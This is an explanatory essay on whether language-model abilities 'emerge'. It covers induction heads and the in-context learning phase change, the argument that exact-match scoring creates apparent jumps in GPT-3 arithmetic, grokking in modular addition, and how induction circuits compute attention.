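# Induction heads and the in-context learning phase change as a test of emergence

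## What it means for an ability to emerge, and what the test requires

An induction head is a component that forms early in the training of transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed that word before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these components form abruptly, and that in the same short window of training the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This finding bears on whether something new has formed inside a language model when it suddenly gains an ability.

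A steep line on a graph may mean that a new mechanism has appeared in the network, or it may result from how the answers were scored. Scoring seems to account for much of the well-known jump in multi-digit arithmetic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats emergence as a hypothesis to break into parts and check, never as an explanation. It says that any claim of emergence has to specify the sequence of models, the test data and the metric, since changing any of them can change the conclusion.

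### How a language model works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one, or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes), so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text.

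The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the size that Olsson and colleagues used, has a loss of about 11.1 nats. Researchers usually report an average over many tokens. A difference between two averages corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a drop of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens has risen by a factor of *e*^0.4, or about 1.5.

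A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer in turn reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. A typical layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all the earlier ones, then brings in a mixture of what those positions hold, in proportion to the weights. A head "attends" to the positions that get a lot of weight. The MLP processes each position separately, so information from earlier text can reach a position only through attention.

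This way of taking a transformer apart follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to models with one or two layers and no MLPs. Later layers can use the output of earlier ones, so heads in different layers can combine. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To watch a circuit form, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training.

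### Two definitions of emergence

The word "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems, where it covers things like the behaviour of an ant colony or the prices in a market, which are hard to work out by looking at the parts one at a time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in an explainer that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this loose sense, because programmers specify only the architecture and the learning procedure and then find out what the trained model can do. That makes it trivial to ask whether a particular ability is emergent, so two narrower definitions are more useful.

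The definition most people in the field have in mind comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. As CSET notes, that sentence mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, but the rest of the paper makes clear that Wei and colleagues mean both. Performance stays near chance until some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance, which nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from small models. One of the paper's examples is Word in Context, a test of semantic understanding. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it even at their largest sizes, but Google's PaLM did better than chance once it reached 540 billion parameters.

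Wei and colleagues do not treat the threshold as a fixed property of the ability. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, and they suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. They also say that there are few compelling explanations of why abilities emerge as they do. Their definition concerns what a model gets right, so a researcher could apply it without examining the model's internals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the definition, alongside the objection that the choice of metric produces the jumps.

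Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, propose a stricter definition. They would call an ability emergent only if successful performance comes with new coarse-grained representations inside the network that produces it. A coarse-grained description is one with far fewer variables that still predicts what the system does. In their example, fluid dynamics predicts how a fluid flows from a handful of bulk quantities, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. They say the bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once you know the bulk quantities, the molecular details add little to the prediction. In a language model, the weights and activations (the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text) correspond to the molecules, and the question is whether some much smaller set of variables can predict the model's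 behavior in their place.

On this view, abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only when its last piece is in place. Its performance jumps at that moment, but they deny that the jump makes anything emergent. They also won't infer emergence from outward behaviour, because training adjusts every component of a language model to an enormous body of human text, and a good score may simply reflect how much went into its training. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in a genuine case of emergence.

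An ability that improves slowly while a compact mechanism forms behind it could therefore meet Krakauer and colleagues' definition but not Wei and colleagues'. A sudden jump on a benchmark with no such mechanism would meet only Wei and colleagues' definition. Both groups appeal to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". In their survey of the literature, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) side with the stricter reading of Anderson and hold that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. That seems right if the question is whether anything new has formed inside the model. But it is a demanding standard, and they concede that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against it.

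### Progress through training, and size across models

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from graphs with different horizontal axes. In the graphs of Wei and colleagues, each point is a separate, finished model, and the axis shows its parameter count or the total computation used to train it. In the graphs of Olsson and colleagues, each curve follows checkpoints of one model, and the axis shows how much text the model had processed by each checkpoint. The term "training compute" can describe either axis, which adds to the confusion.

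The induction-head change is a sudden jump during training. It occurs early in the training of every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied, including small ones. Taken literally, the definition of Wei and colleagues excludes it, because the ability isn't missing from smaller models and present in larger ones (one-layer models aside). It shares a sudden onset with their cases, but whether it also shares a cause must be established case by case.

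There is some evidence on how jumps across model sizes relate to jumps during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that started from different random weights. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most probable next token was correct. On a simple task of repeating a sequence, some runs at the smaller sizes never reached that point. All ten runs did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, and larger models reached it earlier on average. If this pattern is typical, an ability can appear to jump with model size because each run acquires it abruptly, and in a small model this may not happen before training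 stops. The paper leaves open whether the pattern holds for models above a billion parameters or for harder abilities.

Knowing when an ability emerged also doesn't show that it emerged suddenly. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) defines emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy on a task passes a fixed threshold or, alternatively, a set fraction of the model's best score. This definition is sensible for the paper's purpose, which is to find the order in which models acquire tasks, but accuracy that rises slowly and steadily can also pass a threshold.

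Researchers can also plot performance against the loss itself. In experiments described in a survey by Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On certain benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a critical value, and the loss often predicted performance regardless of model size. This suggests that size is less fundamental than how far learning has progressed, though the survey also reports two models with matching loss and very different abilities.

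### Two meanings of in-context learning

The ability in the induction-head case is called in-context learning, an ambiguous term. A model learns in context when it uses earlier text in the input to predict later text better, with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring this.

One way, which they trace to the paper that introduced GPT-3, is few-shot accuracy. The researcher puts a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, say English words with their French translations, adds a new English word, and checks whether the model produces the French. The other way looks at ordinary text and asks how much the loss falls as the context gets longer. A model 500 tokens into a story has more to go on than a model 50 tokens in (the names of the characters, the subject, the style), and a model that uses this material well will have a lower loss at the later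 position. Olsson and colleagues chose this second meaning and reduced it to one number, the in-context learning score:

score = (average loss at the 50th token) − (average loss at the 500th token)

A larger score means more in-context learning. (Their paper sometimes reverses the subtraction.) They say the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

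The score doesn't depend on anyone's choice of task, but, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour either. A model could raise its score considerably by repeating names and phrases from earlier in a document and still be unable to pick up a translation task from three examples. Because the score is a difference, it also doesn't change when a model improves equally at both positions. Olsson and colleagues expect the two kinds of in-context learning to correlate on average, which is plausible, but a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. Wei and colleagues mostly measured few-shot performance, whereas the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues found is in the score.

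### Four questions

To decide whether a jump in ability reflects something new inside a model, it helps to ask:

1. Does the jump survive a continuous measure?
2. Does an identifiable structure form at the same time?
3. Does changing the structure change the ability?
4. Does the structure give a shorter description that still predicts behaviour?

This list is a way of organising the evidence, not a standard from the literature. It is most similar to three questions that Berti and colleagues ask in their survey: whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. The question about measurement comes from the dispute over scoring.

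A continuous measure gives partial credit. If an answer counts only when every token in it is right, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump, an objection that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). In the Pythia runs, Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct token, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and it still rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, those checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000, so a rise that looks abrupt could have been gradual within that interval. A jump that also appears in a continuous measure is a real change in behaviour, but this check doesn't show what caused it.

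Timing only slightly narrows down which structures might explain an ability, because many things change in a network early in training. A structure and an ability appearing together is stronger evidence when the two are measured independently, as they are for induction heads. The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends on repeated sequences of random tokens, while the in-context learning score is computed from the model's loss on real text, and their definitions don't require them to rise together.

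Interventions are stronger evidence. Researchers can remove a structure, make it easier or harder to form, or transplant it. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for 16 heads produced most of the missing performance. They had picked the heads that, when patched individually, had the largest effect on the probability of the right answer, so the experiment shows that the patterns are enough to bring the ability on early. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could have done the task without them. Removing heads tests that more directly, but a damaged model can fail for reasons unrelated to the structure in question.

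The demand for a shorter description is the hardest to meet. For induction heads, the obvious candidate is a rule, which is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The rule fits in one sentence, while the network it describes has millions of parameters or more. One way to test it is to replace a head's real attention weights with the ones the rule dictates and measure how much of the model's predictive success remains. Krakauer and colleagues could call an ability emergent if it arrived gradually, but not if it had no such description. For Wei and colleagues, the description would explain an ability they already count as emergent.

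## Multi-digit arithmetic: a score jump explained by the scoring

Three-digit addition is probably the best-known example of a language model suddenly gaining an ability. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) used it in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* to show that a specific skill can appear abruptly even though overall loss improves smoothly with model size. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Much of the argument about emergence still goes back to these GPT-3 results, although current models do far better. With its reasoning setting at maximum, GPT-5 scored 98.4% on additions that required 15 correct significant digits, according to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025).

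*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, tested models on 2,000 random examples of each type of arithmetic problem and gave credit only for exactly right answers. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the largest model added two-digit numbers perfectly. It got 80.2% of three-digit sums right, about 25% of four-digit sums and 9 to 10% of five-digit sums. The 13-billion-parameter model got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

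Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results. The researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many wrong answers also came from slips such as not carrying a 1, which look more like errors in calculation than errors in recall.

### How exact match makes a gradual gain look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used a simple mathematical model to show how this kind of scoring can produce a jump on its own. Suppose the correct answer has *L* digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact match requires all of them to be right, so the average score is about *p*^*L*. The average number of wrong digits is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For a five-digit answer:

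| Chance of getting each digit right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Between the first two rows, exact match grows more than tenfold, from a score most people would call failure to one right answer in three, while the number of wrong digits per answer only falls from two and a half to one.

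To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on each token falls smoothly as a power law, (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative. The probability of the right token is *e* raised to minus the loss. Treating each digit as one token gives

exact match ≈ exp(−*L* (*N*/*c*)^*α*)

This formula is continuous. Graphs of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which a larger *L* shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. If *α* is −0.5, for example, a five-digit answer needs 25 times as many parameters as a one-digit answer to reach the same exact-match score. A researcher whose models mostly fall on the flat lower part of the curve will see near-zero scores over a wide range of sizes, and then a steep rise at the largest one.

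The same reasoning gives an estimate of per-digit accuracy, *p*, from the GPT-3 scores. If the three digits of each answer are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to *p* of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The model that scored 8% looked nearly incapable of addition, but it would have been getting more than two digits in five right. This is only an illustration, because Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test three-digit addition and real errors aren't independent.

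They acknowledge that assuming independent errors is a problem. A model that forgets to carry may get several digits wrong at once, and when errors cluster in the same answers, exact match is higher than *p*^*L* for a given average *p*. *L* also counts tokens, and a token can hold more than one digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that LLaMA 3, a family of models from Meta, has tokens like "147" in its vocabulary. If a short answer fits in one or two tokens, the exponent is too small to sharpen the curve much. The formula is best treated as a possible explanation for a jump, and it needs testing against the models' actual answers.

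Schaeffer and colleagues give a second cause: a test can be too small to register low accuracy. A test with 100 problems has no possible score between 0 and 1%. Even 2,000 problems may not be enough. If a model gets each of five digits right with probability 0.2, its exact-match accuracy is 0.032%, and about half the time it will get none of the 2,000 problems right. On a graph, the model then appears to lack the ability completely. The GPT-3 family also had no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any change in that range appears as a single step.

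### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four publicly available GPT-3 models from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the familiar jump appeared when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. By that measure, performance improved steadily with model size.

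This is strong evidence because the outputs stayed fixed and only the scoring changed. With additional test problems, even the smallest models sometimes got the exact answer, at a rate above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. But four models are very few points for a claim about smoothness, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next one down, so a sharp change in *p* within that gap would not show up.

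Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, to test whether the explanation extends beyond arithmetic. They reasoned that if emergent abilities were a property of models and tasks, jumps should appear under any sensible metric. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so the score on a question changes abruptly when the correct option becomes the most probable.

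The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, since metrics used on more tasks would account for more of the jumps anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the other scores mostly don't jump. For tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice grade, they also switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns, and the jump disappeared.

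Chance could also explain some of the jumps in any catalogue. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, which with about 40 metrics and about ten model families gives nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million). Some of them would probably show a jump by luck.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. Transformers that classify handwritten characters showed a similar effect when they got credit only for sequences with every character right. These experiments show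 that the choice of metric is enough to create an apparent jump. They can't show that a metric created any particular jump in a language model, so that part of the argument depends on the GPT-3 rescoring.

### A Korean test with several steps

Something similar may happen when a problem has several steps. For *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote questions that combine Korean cultural knowledge with simple reasoning. In one set, the model has to work out a date, which may involve identifying a holiday, adding a few days and converting between the solar and lunar calendars. In the other, it has to work out someone's zodiac sign, which takes up to seven steps. Models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations scored close to zero, and above that level scores rose sharply.

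Son and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the weaker models' accuracy at each step and used it to predict the accuracy of the five strongest. The predictions worked at every step except the last. In the zodiac questions, the last step is a simple division, which is unlikely to be a new ability for a large model, so they suggest that errors accumulate across the steps. This is plausible, since a model that gets each of seven steps right 60% of the time would solve about 3% of the problems, while one that gets each right 90% of the time would solve about 48%.

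Still, Son and colleagues did not test their hypothesis that errors accumulate. If small errors were simply compounding, one might expect the straight-line prediction to get gradually worse over the later steps, but it holds up until the end and then fails. Each set also has only 50 questions, so one right answer is worth two percentage points and a weak model can easily score zero. Son and colleagues expect that splitting the problems into smaller steps would show steady improvement throughout, which would be a good test.

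### Do the jumps really disappear?

Berti and colleagues think Schaeffer and colleagues overstate their case. They point out that some of the edit-distance curves for GPT-3 are irregular, and that nobody measured how well the mathematical model fits them. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph that uses extra test data, because it makes the rise look gentle even though accuracy in some cases goes from below 10% to nearly 100%.

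They are right about the size of the change, but it doesn't refute the scoring explanation. By the formula, a modest rise in *p* produces a large rise in exact match, so explaining the jump doesn't require a sudden change in the model.

They also object that edit distance is a strange way to measure arithmetic. If the right answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724 and a model writes 2724, the answer is off by 7,000 but may be only one edit away. Ignoring place value would be a serious problem in a measure of mathematical skill, but it matters little here because Schaeffer and colleagues use edit distance to test whether the model's outputs change smoothly.

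The dispute over BIG-Bench is partly about how high an emergence score must be to count as emergence. The score divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only above a score of 100, according to Berti and colleagues, who think scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is 8.5, which is below even the lower threshold of 20. The score seems to detect jumps poorly with so few models, and that weakens the claim that most metrics show no emergence.

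They also cite four tasks on which Wei and colleagues found sharp rises even though the scoring gave partial credit: an arithmetic task, one on the periodic table, French–English translation, and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. The jump Jacob Steinhardt reported in French–English translation is weaker evidence than it looks because it was measured with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. BLEU gives partial credit, but simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that it can change sharply after a small change in the error rate for each token, so it can still exaggerate a gradual improvement.

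A more practical objection is that exact match may be what people need. Somebody adding up an invoice has little use for a total with four correct digits out of five. For that person, the rise from 8% to 80% makes a useless tool at least worth checking. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and say they know of no studies of whether people's judgements have thresholds. I think both sides can be right here, because a model can become suddenly more useful without any sudden change inside it.

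### Thresholds under continuous measures

The strongest opposing evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). On four of its twelve benchmarks, models stayed near chance until their training loss fell below about 2.2. Those four consist of exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese. On the other eight, performance improved steadily from the start.

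Du and colleagues then rescored the two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with continuous measures. The probability the models assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, then rose. But the Brier score was already improving before the threshold. A model that ignores the question and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore argue that the early improvement left the models no better than guessing. That interpretation is reasonable, but the models' outputs were still changing while their accuracy stayed flat.

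Du and colleagues suspect that performance on the four benchmarks improved late because those benchmarks are harder. The multiple-choice format probably isn't the cause, since performance on RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark with a similar format, improved from the beginning.

Their result shows that scoring doesn't explain every flat stretch followed by a rise. But it doesn't restore addition as an example of emergence, since they didn't test addition, and they didn't try continuous measures on the maths word problems either. They also describe performance as climbing gradually once the loss passes the threshold, so the ability starts late but doesn't arrive all at once. Because the loss depends on the training text and how the tokenizer divides it, other researchers can't apply the 2.2 threshold to their own models.

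Random variation between training runs may also explain jumps across model sizes. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained between 200 and 250 small transformers at each size on synthetic tasks, including addition with the digits in reverse order. Near the size at which the skill appeared, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The probability of success rose smoothly with size. A graph with one run per size could therefore look abrupt or gradual by chance.

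In a related experiment on MMLU, the separate groups still appeared with a continuous measure based on the loss. This fits the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, in which some small models learned to repeat a sequence and others of the same size didn't. The GPT-3 graph has only one model at each size, so it can't separate differences between models of the same size from the effect of exact-match scoring.

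Two other studies in the same survey report different but compatible results. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and found sharp transitions in how well models learned the facts, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies changed. The transitions appeared in the validation loss, which is continuous. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions with size. Leaderboard models differ in their training data and methods, so even if each family had a sharp threshold, the thresholds would fall at different sizes and the average would be smooth.

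*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures of a small model, including word length and vocabulary development, and takes their agreement as evidence of a real reorganisation. The agreement makes an artefact of any one metric less likely, though it doesn't identify what was reorganised.

### What a scoring explanation leaves open

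Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are completely right about GPT-3, the larger models still got more digits right than the smaller ones, on problems that were almost all absent from the training data. Something inside the networks has to account for that. The scoring argument explains why a smooth rise in *p* makes exact match rise so steeply, but it doesn't explain what made *p* rise.

A smooth curve could come from a single mechanism that gradually gets stronger, or from many small mechanisms that each appear abruptly but at different points, so that their average is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a version of the second idea, the proposal by Michaud and colleagues (2023) that language consists of many discrete subtasks which networks learn separately. They call it very interesting and say explicitly that language models may have real emergent abilities. Ganguli and colleagues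 compare overall loss to a seasonal average and a specific skill to the weather on a particular day, since the average can be predictable even when individual days are not.

A smooth curve is therefore no better than a steep one as evidence about what happens inside the network. If behaviour alone can't establish emergence, as Krakauer and colleagues hold, it can't rule emergence out either. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, goes further and says that the debate over metrics and loss thresholds misses the nature of emergence, which he locates in the nonlinear interaction of many simple units. But that description fits nearly everything a large neural network does, so researchers still have to look inside the network to decide whether addition has a distinctive mechanism.

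The clearest example of what they can find is modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Small networks that learn it show what is called grokking. They get the training sums right early but do badly on unseen sums until, often much later, their accuracy on those rises sharply.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does addition modulo 113. It represents each number as a set of angles and combines them using trigonometric identities, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint. One measure is how well the network performs with only the few frequencies that the algorithm uses. Another is how much worse it performs without those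 frequencies.

These measures showed the circuit growing gradually while performance on unseen sums was still poor. The network had first memorised the training examples, and the memorised answers interfered with the general solution. Performance jumped once training had removed most of the memorisation, by which time the circuit was largely in place.

The jump in accuracy on modular addition can't come from multiplying the probabilities for several digits, since each answer is a single token. The loss on unseen sums also falls sharply, so the jump in behaviour is real, but it follows a gradual change inside the network. The timing of a jump in accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to when a mechanism formed, even when the metric didn't cause the jump.

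It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained repeatedly on the same small set of sums, whereas a language model is trained on enormously varied text and is usually far from memorising all of it. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model might nevertheless have fitted certain patterns thoroughly, such as numerical addition, while still fitting the rest of the text poorly. If so, something like grokking could happen to one skill without showing up in the overall loss.

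Researchers have found that language models that can add do it in a much messier way than a single algorithm would. *Modular Arithmetic* (the title refers to separate modules, not to clock arithmetic) reports that models have distinct pathways for the digits in different positions. This is true even of LLaMA 3, which can take in several digits as one token. Separate pathways make it more reasonable to give each digit its own probability, although the digits still depend on each other through carrying. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined how Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, adds numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers had expected a model that performs well to learn general rules, but concluded that this one hadn't.

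Both papers study fully trained models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also looked at how the mechanism develops during training. They found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, and each promotes the answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron is reliable, but many of them together promote the right answer.

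In checkpoints of a Pythia model, these heuristics developed gradually over training and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic accuracy from early on. This is consistent with a smooth rise in *p* behind the jump in exact match. The heuristics are much less compact than the small network's rotation algorithm, because describing them requires listing a great many patterns. Whether GPT-3 learned addition in the same way is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues could collect its answers through OpenAI's public interface, but they couldn't inspect its neurons or earlier checkpoints.

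## How an induction head works

An induction head is far easier to describe than the collection of heuristics language models use for arithmetic. Its rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], where the second A is the current token and B is the token the head promotes as the next one.

The opening of the first Harry Potter book, a common test passage in this research, shows why the rule is useful. One tokenizer splits "Dursley" into three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared, the rule predicts "ley" whenever "urs" appears again, so a model can complete the name without having learned it in training. Olsson and colleagues stress that the rule works for any A and B, rather than relying on a memorised table of which words tend to follow which. The rule can also reproduce whole phrases, since each token the model copies becomes the next A.

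An induction head works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head copies each token's identity into the position after it, so every position stores both its own token and the one before. The induction head then attends to positions where the stored previous token matches the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict the token at those positions.

### Where to attend and what to copy

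For the current position, an attention head computes a vector called a query. For that position and each earlier one, it computes two more vectors, a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a position's key is that position's score. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its position's weight and adds the results.

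Elhage and colleagues divide this computation into two circuits. The query-key circuit determines where the head attends. The output-value circuit determines how a token affects the prediction if the head attends to it. The two circuits use separate parameters, so researchers can record a head's attention weights, hold them fixed, and study only what it copies. In a copying head, the output-value circuit raises the logit of whichever token gets the attention. (A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, before softmax converts the scores into probabilities.)

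A later head can use an earlier head's output to compute its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Induction heads mostly rely on composition through the keys.

A little algebra shows how this works. Let *a* be the vector for the current token, *b* the vector for the token at some earlier position, and *p* the vector for the token just before *b*. The matrix *P* stands for what the previous-token head does to a token when it copies it forward, and *W* combines the induction head's query and key matrices. Leaving out all other heads, the score for the earlier position is

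score = *a* · *W*(*b* + *Pp*) = *a* · *Wb* + *a* · *WPp*

The term *a* · *Wb* compares the current token with the token at the earlier position, which doesn't help find what came after the last A. The term *a* · *WPp* compares the current token with the token just before that position. In an induction head, this second term must dominate, and it must be large when *a* and *p* are the same token. This is possible because the previous-token head can write its copy of the preceding token into a separate part of the residual stream, so *W* can act on that copy and not on the position's own token.

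Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of a small two-layer model for this structure. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that it maps a token towards itself rather than towards its opposite. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The check was not circular, because Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong connection to an earlier head, and a strong connection doesn't have to be positive.

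### A worked example

In this example, the sequence is C A B D A and the current token is the final A. A position scores 4 if its stored predecessor matches the current token, and 0 otherwise.

| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | A | C | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | B | A | 4 | 0.93 |
| 4 | D | B | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.02 |

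Only position 3 has A as its predecessor. Softmax gives it an attention weight of *e*^4/(*e*^4 + 4), or about 0.93. The output-value circuit then raises the logit of B by far more than that of any other token, and the model predicts B.

In a longer text with 499 other positions scoring 0, a score of 4 would give the matching position only about 10% of the attention. It would need a score of about 8.8 to get 93% again. A trained head therefore has to score matches much higher than near misses.

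The attention weights have to add up to 1 even when the current token hasn't appeared before. Elhage and colleagues found that in that case the induction heads attend to a special token at the start of the text, which has almost no effect because that token's value vector is small. If the current token has appeared several times before, the idealised head gives equal attention to every token that followed it, so the most frequent continuation gets the largest boost.

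A real network can come close to this textbook version. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs. The model saw a list of items with their labels, then one of the items again, and had to give its label. When they rewrote the trained weights in terms of tokens and positions, each layer had one dominant pattern. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the current item with the item that the first had copied, and the output layer produced the label at the matching position. But the task rewarded only induction and the vocabulary had just 32 tokens, so a language model is unlikely to be as tidy.

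### Why one layer isn't enough

In a single-layer model, no information has moved between positions when the head computes its scores. The key at position 3 can therefore reflect the token there, B, and its position, but not that the previous token was A. If the sequence were A C B D A instead of C A B D A, the right prediction would be C, but a single-layer head would give position 3 the same score as before because it would still hold B.

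One-layer models instead learn a large set of associations between three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For instance, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the model makes "mind" more likely. Because one circuit determines where a head attends and another determines which tokens it promotes, the head can't treat each combination separately. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

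One-layer models copy from earlier text. In one of them, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying heads by the eigenvalue measure. But these heads attend to words that could plausibly come next, based on which words usually go together in the training text. They can't look up what followed the current word the last time it appeared, so a one-layer model does poorly with unfamiliar pairings.

The limit applies to models of ordinary width. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a result by Sanford and colleagues (2024) that a single layer can perform the induction task if its hidden dimension, the length of the vector at each position, grows exponentially. The small models that Olsson and colleagues used had a hidden dimension of 768. One layer is therefore enough in principle, but two layers can perform the task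 with a far smaller hidden dimension.

### How researchers detect induction heads

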